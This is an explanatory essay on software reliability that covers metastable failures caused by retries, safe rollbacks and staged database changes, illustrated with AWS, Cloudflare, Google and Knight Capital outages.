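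Suppose a database can serve 300 requests a second and receives 280. Its clients, the programs that send the requests, wait one second for an answer and then retry once. The database freezes for two seconds. By the end of the freeze, 560 requests have arrived and the clients that sent the first 280 have also sent a retry, so 840 are waiting. At 300 a second, the database needs 2.8 seconds to get through them. A new request has to wait behind them, so its client sends it again after one second. The same happens to every later request, so 560 arrive each second instead of 280, and the queue grows by 260 a second.

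The freeze has ended, but the overload will continue indefinitely. The database is processing 300 requests a second, its maximum, and every response arrives after the client has timed out.

The operators might turn some customers away. If they cut the original load to 200 requests a second, retries bring the total to 400 and the queue keeps growing. The database can keep up with both requests and retries only if the original load is below 150. After a minute of overload, about 16,400 requests are waiting. At an original load of 140, the queue shrinks by only 20 requests a second, so the delays last another 13 minutes. After that, the database can handle an original load of 280 again.

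Restarting the database and throwing away the queue is much faster. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, considers metastability an important reason why turning a distributed system off and on again so often works (*Metastability and Distributed Systems*).

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system is certain to be stable:

stable load = normal capacity ÷ (largest factor by which the load can grow × largest factor by which capacity can shrink)

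In the example, one retry can double the load and the capacity does not change, so the limit is 300 ÷ (2 × 1) = 150. Allowing more retries lowers the limit.

| Retries allowed per request | Largest load, as a multiple of the original | Database is stable below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 requests a second |
| 1 | 2 | 150 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 |
| No limit | No limit | No load is safe |

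In an incident at Twitter that Huang and colleagues studied from the inside, a core service lost capacity during a test at peak load. It began to spend more time on garbage collection, the routine work of reclaiming memory. Unfinished jobs took up memory, so a longer queue meant more garbage collection, which slowed the jobs and made the queue longer still. Operators reduced the load in three rounds. During the second, the load was more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the share of successful requests was still falling. It stayed too low until the operators restarted the service.

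A vulnerable system may survive one shock and fail after another that is barely larger, so surviving several shocks gives an operator little assurance about the next one. Huang and colleagues showed this with a group of three database servers handling about 6,200 requests a second. They took away 80% of the main server's processing power for ten seconds, and the database had not recovered when the run ended, after 500 seconds. Useful work fell by about 90%, while clients were attempting around 20,000 requests a second. The database recovered when the cut was 78% instead of 80%, when it lasted nine seconds instead of ten, and when the load was about 30% lower.

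### Why operators choose to run in the vulnerable state

The owner of the example database could keep its load below 150, but would then pay for a machine that is at least half idle on ordinary days. Operators generally accept the risk because running close to capacity is much more efficient. Some systems cannot avoid the risk, as Charapko argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024).

The choice also depends on earlier decisions. Suppose a company's database receives 100 requests a second and each can be retried once, which is stable. When the load reaches 160, a database with a capacity just over 320 would restore stability, but nothing has gone wrong, so nobody buys one. Later the team adds a cache that answers 90% of requests, and traffic grows to 2,800 requests a second, of which the database receives only 280. To be sure of surviving an empty cache and a retry of every request, the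 database would now need a capacity of 5,600, nearly nineteen times what it has. If the company had added databases as it grew, it could have served the same customers without this problem, though it would have paid more every year. Now it would have to buy all the missing capacity at once.

Everyday measurements have the same effect on operators. Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that reviews it weekly will conclude that retries help. But the same retries can turn a small outage into a lasting one. In the table above, going from one retry to two reduces the stable load from 150 to 100, which nobody would notice on a normal day.

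Brooker recommends the 2021 paper but thinks it overstates how new its idea is. He writes that such failures are well known in control systems, health care and operations research, and he had discussed the problem himself at a 2019 workshop under the name "bistability". He has a point, since engineers already spoke of retry storms and death spirals, and Facebook had used the phrase "metastable failure state" in the title of a 2014 blog post. Bronson and colleagues added a common description of failures that had seemed unrelated, which allowed other researchers to look for them in outage reports.

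### Metastable failures in public outage reports

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. To identify metastable failures, they looked for a temporary trigger, something that multiplied the work or kept performance low afterwards, and typical repairs such as turning requests away. They found 21 cases, and the Twitter case brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers relied on judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

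About 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, or unnoticed bugs. Huang and colleagues put load spikes at around 35%, although their table lists a load spike for at least ten of the 21 public cases. Around 45% of cases had more than one trigger. Retries kept the failure going in more than half of cases.

The study's text gives a range of 1.5 to 73.5 hours for the outages, but its table also lists one of 1.15 hours and one of about ten minutes. The ten-minute case was a database running at 10% to 30% of its capacity, which recovered by itself once the trigger ended, so it is an example of the stable state. Of the 18 public cases with a recorded duration, seven lasted between four and ten hours. These figures cover failures serious enough for a public report, so they can't show how common metastable failures are or how long a typical one lasts.

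Operators turned load away in more than half the cases. They found it hard to know how much to turn away without understanding what was keeping the failure going. This led to long recoveries and drastic steps such as restarting servers.

Some repairs made later failures worse. After its SimpleDB database failed in 2014, AWS decided that the storage servers had stopped trying to reach a locking service they depended on too early, and should keep retrying. Unlimited retries can make such an overload much worse. About a year later, another AWS database, DynamoDB, failed in a similar way when its storage servers kept retrying. After an outage in 2013, Spotify's engineers began recording more detail about failed requests. In the next outage, the extra recording made each retry use more resources and added to the overload.

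### Predicting metastable failures

Testing a real service under every combination of load, queue length, timeout and retry limit is too slow and expensive. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how AWS narrows down the combinations first. Engineers start with a queueing theory model that tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting for a retry, and calculates whether each number is most likely to rise or fall. This takes seconds at most. They check the dangerous-looking combinations in a simulation, which takes minutes, and then on real machines running an imitation of the service, which takes hours. They test the service itself only after these steps.

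In their example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. In a simulation, traffic rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server was still stuck half an hour later. With a limit of 35, it turned away more requests during the surge but recovered. A full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds, three times the clients' timeout, while a full queue of 35 means a wait of only 3.5 seconds.

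The predictions are approximate. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher on the real machines than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues warn that none of the modelling has much practical value until a test of the actual service confirms it.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a system will take to recover. Their example server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, and its clients wait nine seconds for a reply and retry up to three times. The server's queue was still full 600 seconds after a 200-second spike in requests, but it recovered quickly when they limited arrivals to 8 a second. The expected recovery time rises steeply if the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. Without retries, the same model has no metastable state, which the researchers think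 partly explains why queueing theorists had paid so little attention to the problem.

Such a calculation could keep an operator from turning away many customers unnecessarily. The earlier formula guarantees that this server is stable only below 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 requests a second, because it assumes that every request uses all its retries. An operator relying on it would turn away about three quarters of the load, whereas in the model turning away less than a sixth was enough.

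In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this line of work concentrates on the symptom, overload, and misses the cause. The cause, they say, is a loop in which each part of a system reacts sensibly to a problem but creates a problem for another part. A client that gets no answer sends its request again. The server works through its queue in order, including repeats of requests it has already answered. Together, these reactions keep the queue full. The loop exists even when load is low, but it causes a failure only when the system consistently prioritizes the harmful work over the useful work.

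This suggests a remedy other than turning customers away. If the server puts retries in a separate queue and always serves original requests first, the failure can disappear. In the database example, the 280 original requests a second fit within the capacity of 300. The database answers each one in time, so the client has no reason to retry, and the database can use its remaining capacity of 20 requests a second to clear the backlog. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer this to making clients wait longer and longer between retries, which also works in their model but delays the answers.

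Their account also covers failures that don't look like overload, such as one on a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers in one data centre kept swinging up and down. The remedy is harder to apply than to model because the server has to tell a retry from a new request, and Brooker notes that many real systems have no clear order of priority, or none that the business would accept. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states.

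### The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

The long AWS outage of October 2025 began with a fault in DynamoDB, which many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, and AWS automatically updates hundreds of thousands of DNS records for it. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan of the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can fail without harm.

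Two of the Enactors collided in a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. AWS gives the sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, started applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
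4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one that had just come back into use.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, the deletion removed every address behind DynamoDB's main DNS name in the region. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m.

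By then AWS had a second problem, in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each of EC2's physical servers and renews it by checking in with the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the outage. Virtual machines already running were not affected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

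When DynamoDB came back, the lease manager began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and the manager queued more attempts and soon stopped making progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the manager's repeated attempts sustained the overload after DynamoDB had recovered.

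AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Its engineers tried several fixes cautiously, to avoid making matters worse. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the lease manager, which emptied those machines' queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. It took 1 hour 49 minutes to find a fix that worked and another 1 hour 14 minutes for it to take effect.

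A backlog from the hours when the lease manager was stuck then overloaded the program that sends new virtual machines the network settings they need. New machines started but could not reach the network properly until 10:36.

Those delays made the health checks of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, unreliable. The load balancers were checking new machines whose network settings had not arrived, so the checks alternated between failing and passing. The load balancers kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back, which added to the checking system's work and delayed it further. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal. They started lifting the limits on new requests at 11:23, and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m.

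| What was holding up recovery | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's addresses were missing | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min |
| The lease manager was overloaded | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min |
| Network settings arrived late | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min |
| Limits on requests were still in place | 10:36 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 3 h 14 min |

The consequences lasted 11 hours 25 minutes, more than four times as long as the first fault. Only part of this was metastable failure, since nothing in AWS's account suggests that the large network backlog was sustaining itself. Still, a tested way of restarting the lease manager would probably have saved much of the time before 4:14, which would have left a smaller network backlog.

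AWS is building tests of the lease manager's recovery. It also plans to limit incoming work based on queue length and to cap how much equipment a load balancer can remove at once.

### A restart procedure

An operator can prepare for most of this. One example is the company whose database can handle 300 requests a second. The company normally receives 2,800 requests a second, and its cache answers 90% of them. Now all its systems are off, the cache is empty and customers are waiting.

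Before admitting any traffic, operators should plan to track how many answers reach clients that are still waiting for them. Processor use and requests served are misleading, because both can look excellent during a metastable failure. To count only timely answers, either the clients must report them or the server must know each request's deadline, and engineers have to build this before the outage. Busy machines with few timely answers are the clearest sign that a restart is failing.

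Next, they limit retries, preferably to none until the restart is over. Customers then see brief errors that a retry would have hidden. The limit also applies only to programs the company controls, and people will still press the refresh button. If requests arrive much faster than the number of admitted customers would explain, something is still retrying.

Then they clear the queues of requests whose clients have given up, and set a maximum queue length so that new requests don't wait too long. If clients wait one second, the example database should never have more than 300 requests queued. A request at the front of the queue that is older than the clients' time limit is a sign of trouble. Work that is too important to discard, such as payments, has to go into a separate store for later, which takes effort and delays those customers. During the October outage, AWS worked through the backlog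 of queued messages for Lambda, its service for running small programs, instead of dropping it.

Operators need to fill the cache before the full load returns. They can load the most popular items in advance, at a pace the database can sustain, or admit a small number of customers whose requests fill it. Loading in advance makes everyone wait longer, and if the items come from an old copy of the cache, prices or stock levels may be outdated. If the *hit rate*, the share of requests that the cache can answer, levels off well below its usual level, the cache has not filled properly and admitting more customers will overload the database.

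The operators can now admit customers in steps, the reverse of load shedding. The number they can admit depends on the cache's hit rate, because only requests the cache cannot answer reach the database.

| Hit rate | Admit fewer than, with no retries | Admit fewer than, with one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 requests a second | 150 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 80% | 1,500 | 750 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1,500 |

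Staged admission means turning some customers away even when the machines seem to have room for them, and someone has to choose which ones. AWS made a similar choice when it was short of machines for Lambda, giving priority to requests where a caller was waiting for the result and holding back background work. After each step, the operators wait for the queue to settle. If it keeps growing, they have admitted too many customers. Going back one step may not be enough, because the backlog now adds to the load, so they may have to admit even fewer or clear the queue again.

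With retries off and a 90% hit rate, the full 2,800 requests a second are within the limit. The operators should turn retries back on only when the queue is empty and the hit rate is steady. Allowing one retry lowers the limit to 1,500, which puts the system back in the vulnerable state it was in before the outage.

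## Making releases and data changes that can be undone

Restarting a system brings back the version that was running when it stopped. If a new release caused the trouble, operators want the previous version. They can reinstall the old code, but whether that works depends on what the new version did while it was running.

### Why old code may not restore the old system

Suppose a new version of a program starts compressing files before it saves them. The old version cannot decompress files, so once the new version has saved one, rolling back to the old version leaves a file that the program cannot open. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, which gives this example, reports that the most common reason for being unable to roll back is a change of protocol, meaning the format or rules programs follow when they store or exchange data.

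Other programs may have changed too. In another of AWS's examples, servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. A programmer changes the interval to ten seconds. This would work if all the servers ran the same version, but AWS updates them a few at a time. While both versions are running, the old servers keep closing their connections to the new ones. The same thing happens during a rollback, so even this change to one number is unsafe to install or undo.

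Some effects are outside the system altogether. An email or a stock market order stays sent, whatever the sender reinstalls.

Old code can also fail in a new way when it meets new data. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a faulty data file reached every machine in the company's network. The file was used to score how likely a visitor was to be a bot, an automated program. It crashed the newer version of the software that handles customers' traffic. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites with rules against bots would have blocked many real people. During the outage, engineers moved two services back to an older version. This reduced the damage but did not end the outage, because the fault was in the file.

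### Finding the point of no return

The *point of no return* in a change is the step after which nobody can restore the earlier version without loss. To find it, go through the plan one step at a time. After each step, imagine having to reinstall the earlier version at that moment, and ask:

1. Can the earlier version read everything that programs have saved since the change began?
2. Can it work with all the other programs, in the versions now running?
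3. Does all the data it needs still exist?
4. Can people live with everything the new version has already sent or done outside the system?

The first step that produces a "no" is the point of no return. In the compression example, all four answers are "yes" when the engineers install the new version, but the first becomes "no" when the program saves its first file, perhaps a second later. The plan therefore has to include what customers and automatic jobs will do, because they often take the step that can't be undone.

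AWS moves this point by splitting such a change into two releases. In its example, a service stores data as XML and the team wants to switch to JSON, another text format. In the *Prepare* phase, every server gets a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. In the *Activate* phase, the servers start writing JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | After it has saved data, engineers can return to |
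|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original | XML | XML | |
| 2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Version 1 |
| 3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Version 2, but not version 1 |

Adjacent versions are compatible, so the engineers can always go back one step, but not two. AWS therefore waits between the phases, usually for a few days, until it is sure it will not need version 1 again. It also checks that every server has version 2 before it installs version 3. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers have the new version, and any server still on version 1 would fail when it received JSON.

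Some changes need only one release. The new version can safely add a field if the old version ignores fields it does not recognise and keeps them when it saves a record. If the old version drops unknown fields, it will erase the new data from every record it updates.

AWS tests rolling back a release as well as deploying it. With simulated traffic running, it installs the new version on half the servers of a test system, then on all of them, and then rolls back the same way. AWS has missed faults when a test system had only one server per service, or when engineers updated all the servers at once to save time, because the old and new versions never ran side by side as they would have in production.

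### Changing a database in stages

*Expand/Contract* (Hodgson, 2023) works through a database change on a blogging platform. The database has a yes-or-no field, "is published", for each post. The owners want to offer some posts only to paying members, so they need a new field with three values: draft, members and public. One program, the writer, saves the posts, and another, the reader, displays them.

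To replace the old field in a single step, the team would have to shut down the site and change the database and both programs together. The old programs would fail as soon as the old field disappeared, and the new programs cannot run until the new field exists. If anything went wrong, the team would have to convert the data back while the site was down, using a reverse conversion it may never have tested. Even a shutdown would not help with programs the team doesn't control, such as apps on customers' phones.

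The alternative is to keep both fields for a while. Hodgson describes four stages, two of which combine two actions, so there are six steps in total.

| Stage | Does the previous version still run? | Do the original programs still run? | What is lost by going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new field, empty | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 2. The writer fills in both fields | Yes | Yes | New-field values for posts saved after going back |
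| 3. Copy the old posts' values into the new field | Yes | Yes | The work of copying |
| 4. The reader uses the new field | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless a post is for members only |
| 5. The writer stops filling in the old field | Yes | They run, but display out-of-date information | Old-field values for posts saved since; the team can rebuild them from the new field |
| 6. Delete the old field | Yes | No | The old field, which the team would have to create and fill again |

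In stage 1, the new field has to be optional, or the old writer will be unable to save posts. Copying comes after stage 2 because otherwise the old writer could save more posts that the copying program would miss. The copying program should fill in only empty fields, so that it never replaces a recent value with an older one.

Up to stage 4, the team can reinstall the original programs at any time. From stage 5 onwards, it has to copy the values back to the old field first. If a blogger withdraws a post during stage 5, the old field still contains "yes", and the original reader would publish the post again.

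The team cannot always rebuild the old field from the new one, as it could after a simple renaming, because a members-only post has no equivalent in the old field. If the writer enters "yes", going back to the original reader makes the post free to everyone, and if it enters "no", members lose access to a post they have paid for. The platform therefore passes the point of no return when the first blogger chooses "members", which could happen as early as stage 4, while the old field is still in place. The team can delay this by hiding the new option until it trusts everything else. "No" is the safer value for the old field, because the team can make a hidden post visible again later but cannot undo its exposure to people who aren't members.

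Hodgson advises teams to finish quickly. A practised team that can release at will needs an hour or two, and a team that releases every two weeks needs a month or two. This advice is hard to reconcile with AWS's wait of several days. One compromise, based on the stages in the table, is to move quickly through stages 1 to 4, then wait before stages 5 and 6 until every regular job, including the monthly ones, has run on the new field. Hodgson also says a team that can shut its system down for a while should consider making the change in one step. A clinic that closes at night and has a tested backup would lose little by doing so.

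### Staged rollout and feature flags

A *staged rollout* gives a new version to a few machines or customers before the rest. Brooker (2022) points out that this limits the harm faults do if enough time passes between steps and somebody is looking for trouble, but it does not make faults less likely. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes a typical rollout that replaces at most a third of a system's machines at a time, so the others can carry the load. At Cloudflare, each team decides in advance which measurements would show that a release has failed. The release goes to employees first, then to customers on free plans and then to everyone else, and any failed step starts an automatic rollback.

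Some teams keep the complete old system running next to the new one and switch traffic between them, which is called a *blue-green deployment*. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* notes that this makes rollback nearly instant but adds the cost of running two full environments. If the two environments share a database, though, the old system still has to handle the new data after a rollback. freeCodeCamp's *How to manage blue-green deployments on AWS ECS with database migrations* calls the promise of instant rollback "hollow" once the database has changed too much for the old system to work with it.

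A *feature flag* is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without anyone reinstalling it. Engineers can install new code everywhere with the flag off, turn it on for a few customers and turn it off again within seconds.

Installing code gradually doesn't help if the code starts working everywhere at once. This happened to Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, according to Google's incident report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had added a check to Service Control, the program that decides whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. Google rolled out the check region by region without trouble, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control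 crashed around the world. The new code had no feature flag, and Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

The code did have a "red-button", an emergency switch to turn it off. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had the switch working everywhere within 40 minutes. The smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google needed a restart procedure as well as the switch.

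An emergency switch can also cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used its "killswitch" to turn off an internal testing tool. It had used the switch in earlier incidents and had a written procedure, but it had never applied the switch to a rule that runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code failed when it tried to read the rule's missing result. The failure affected customers who account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), the bug had existed for years, and undoing the change fixed the problem. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post by a reliability engineer, still strongly favours killswitches, because operators need ways to alter a running system when something unexpected happens. That seems right, but a switch that has worked in some cases may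 still fail in cases where no one has used it.

Changing a flag is a kind of release. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud turned off a flag by mistake, causing a disruption that lasted 8 hours 42 minutes (Google Cloud, 2025). Cloudflare rolled out new software in stages but not configuration changes, which reached its whole network within seconds in both the November and December outages. It has since built Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration changes gradually and rolls them back automatically.

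### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made trades over about 45 minutes that eventually cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of an investigation by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

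Knight's order router received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until each customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg after the change.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

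On 1 August, orders began to arrive with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received. Knight's staff could not find the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. This restored the old version, which still contained Power Peg, and because orders kept arriving with the flag set, those servers developed the same fault as the eighth. In total, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

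The old version had run for years without harm because no orders carried the flag. By 1 August the orders had changed, so returning to the old code would no longer have restored the system as it worked in July, and the answer to the test's second question would have been no. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the orders would not have started Power Peg on any server. Installing the code in stages did not reveal the fault either, because the exchange's programme had not begun and the new code was not yet in use. Google's rollout thirteen years later had the same weakness.

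Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC also found that Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the bad trades even before anyone understood them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

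### Getting deleted data back

If a change has destroyed data, stopping or reversing it only prevents further damage. The lost data has to come from a backup. Many databases offer *point-in-time recovery*, which combines a full copy with a log of every later change. To return to its state at 1:59 p.m., the database loads the last full copy made before then and repeats the logged changes up to that time.

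If a faulty release went live at 2 p.m. and staff noticed at 5, restoring the backup over the live database would also erase three hours of good orders. It is usually better to restore the backup to a separate machine and copy back only the records that were damaged. That takes longer, and somebody has to work out which records are damaged and whether newer ones depend on them.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how Cloudflare had to make such a repair. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells the rest of the internet how to reach those addresses. A new automatic task was meant to delete the blocks of addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. Because of a bug in its request, the task received a list of all the blocks instead and began deleting them, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's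 products.

The deletions started at 17:56. An engineer stopped the task at 18:46, by which time about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. In most cases only the announcement to the rest of the internet was missing. Many customers could restore it themselves with a switch in Cloudflare's control panel, and by about 20:20 engineers had brought back around 800 blocks. Roughly 300 others had also lost their settings, so the switch did not work. Engineers had to recover these from the database and send them to every machine in the network, which they finished at 23:03. The damage took 50 minutes to do and another 4 hours 17 minutes to repair. (Cloudflare gives a total of 6 hours 7 minutes, an hour more than its own timeline.)

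Tuber and Trumic attribute part of the delay to Cloudflare's use of one database both to store customers' settings and to run the network. Engineers had no separate record of the last working state to switch back to, so they had to work from database snapshots. Cloudflare plans to keep such records and to halt any process that withdraws or deletes addresses unusually fast. A team can also mark records as deleted and remove them only some weeks later, so that it can reverse most accidental deletions in minutes.

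### Compensating for effects that nobody can reverse

Restoring a backup cannot reverse a payment that has reached someone else's bank account. The sender can only take a *compensating action*, such as asking for a refund. A *saga* organises a long job into steps, each with a compensating action ready.

Sagas date from 1987 and addressed a database problem: a long job that ran as a single transaction held on to records until it finished, which made many short jobs wait. A saga divides the long job into short transactions T1, T2, ..., Tn and gives each one a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on. If everything succeeds, the system runs T1 to Tn. If a step fails after j steps have completed, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj to C1.

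Suppose a travel agency's system reserves a seat on a flight, charges the customer's card and then fails to book a hotel because it is full. The system refunds the card and then releases the seat. But each step of a saga is visible to others as soon as it is finished, so another traveller may have found the flight full and booked elsewhere, and releasing the seat does not bring that traveller back. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation leaves the database consistent and preserves the work that other transactions have done since, but the result may differ from what would have happened without the original action.

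A step with no good compensation should therefore come last. The agency should send the tickets only after the hotel has confirmed. Compensating actions can fail too, so the system has to be able to repeat them without refunding the customer twice. Before a new release, the team can list everything the release might wrongly send out and decide who would correct it. A bill for the wrong amount, for example, needs a correction and perhaps a phone call, which people have to handle outside the software.

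### Rolling back or repairing forward

Some teams always roll back a faulty release. Others always *repair forward*, which means fixing the fault in a newer version.

The best argument for rolling back is that engineers need to know only which change to undo, without having to understand the fault. In Cloudflare's November outage, engineers worked on several repairs at once, and Prince reports that restoring an earlier version of the data file was the fastest. They began concentrating on this at 13:37 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. First they had to stop the program that produced the file, because it made a new one every five minutes and would soon have replaced the good version. The first errors had appeared at 11:28, more than two hours before the team settled on this repair. The file switched between good and bad versions at first, which looked like an attack, and the original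 cause was a change to database permissions that had seemed unrelated.

Repairing forward is necessary after the point of no return. It is also better when the old version has a worse fault than the new one, such as a security hole that the release was meant to close. A team that always repairs forward doesn't have to support old formats or fill in two fields at once. This policy can suit a team that makes small changes and can release a correction within minutes. But programmers have to write and test new code during an outage, while customers wait and the damage may continue.

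Rolling back is the better default up to the point of no return, after which a team can only repair forward. The team should record where that point is before each release, because people are bad at working it out during an emergency. Knight rolled back when it was not safe to do so, and the result was worse than doing nothing. If nobody is sure whether a rollback is safe, turning off the affected function is usually the better first step, provided the business can do without it for an hour.

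### The cost of keeping a way back

Each of these methods adds something to the system that can go wrong. While a program fills in two fields, they can hold inconsistent data. Ten on-or-off feature flags can be combined in 1,024 ways, and no team tests them all. The code behind an old flag can also be left in the system, as Power Peg was. Safety tools can fail too. The task that deleted Cloudflare's addresses in February was part of a programme the company had started after the 2025 outages to make its changes safer.

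The leftovers tend to stay because customers get the new feature before cleanup begins. Hodgson has seen several teams struggle to reach the last stage of a database change for this reason.

Teams can require anyone who adds a temporary flag, duplicate field or old-format reader to record who will remove it, by what date and under what condition, and can treat the change as unfinished until the addition is removed. The condition is that the team no longer expects to need the old version and nothing has used the old path during one full cycle of the slowest regular job. For the service that changed from XML to JSON, AWS would also have to rewrite every old record in JSON before removing the ability to read XML.

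When the condition holds, the team turns off the old path, waits a little, deletes the code and checks that no machine still has it. It deletes the old data last and never reuses the flag's name. If the team still needs the old path after the removal date, it can set a new date, but it must then test the old path with every release, like any other part of the product. Emergency switches are meant to stay, so they don't need a removal date, but the team does need to use them regularly on every kind of rule or function they are supposed to turn off.

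A program can easily check the dates. It should warn the team about an overdue flag but not block new releases, since the next release might fix an outage.

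## Removing or replacing a component that others depend on

A team can delete one of its own old flags once it has checked that none of its code still uses the flag. Removing a service that other teams use is harder, because the owner knows the service's documented behavior but not everything those teams rely on.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, an engineer who worked on large migrations at Google, wrote that if a system has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever its documentation promises. This is now known as *Hyrum's law*.

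Suppose a university has a service that stores room bookings. Other programs use it to look up a room's bookings for the day, and the documentation doesn't specify their order. In practice they arrive in the order they were made, because the database happens to store them that way. The programmers of the screens outside the rooms notice this, so when two groups have booked the same room, they have the screen show the first one on the list, which seems fair.

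Then the booking team moves to a faster database, which returns the list in no particular order, and the screens start turning people away from rooms they were the first to book. The team never promised to keep the list in order, but people are angry, so it adds a step that sorts the list. Sorting takes a little longer on busy days, and the cleaners' rota program, which waits half a second for an answer, now sometimes times out and leaves a room out. Half a second had always been enough before. To speed things up, the team keeps a sorted copy ready and refreshes it every ten minutes. Programs written for the service after that may rely on the list being sorted, arriving instantly or changing only every ten minutes.

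Errors can become permanent in the same way. Suppose the service's times are an hour late in summer because a programmer forgot that the clocks change, and every program that uses them subtracts an hour. If the booking team corrects the error, all those programs will be an hour early, and any program that stops subtracting before the correction will be an hour late. With three callers, the teams could change everything together one evening, but with three hundred they will probably never manage it. The booking team will then have to offer correct times alongside the wrong ones and wait for callers to switch.

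Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that when a change breaks something, users complain, and their complaints can force a system's makers to keep behaviour they would rather drop.

Taken literally, the law is too strong, since plenty of behaviour never matters to anyone, but the owner can't tell in advance which behaviour is safe to change. One defence is to vary whatever the documentation doesn't guarantee. The programming language Go deliberately varies the order in which a program goes through some collections of data, so programmers learn early not to rely on it. The booking team could have shuffled its lists from the first day, but once the screens relied on the order, shuffling would have caused the same trouble as the new database.

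### Google's planned outages of Chubby

People can also come to rely on a service being available more of the time than its owner promised. This happened with Chubby, which programs at Google use to agree on matters such as which copy of a database is the main one. The engineer Marc Alvidrez describes what happened in *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large systems.

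The global version of Chubby, which had copies in different parts of the world, failed so rarely that engineers on other teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of the outages affected Google's users. Making Chubby more reliable would have made these outages rarer, but it would also have encouraged more engineers to assume that it never failed.

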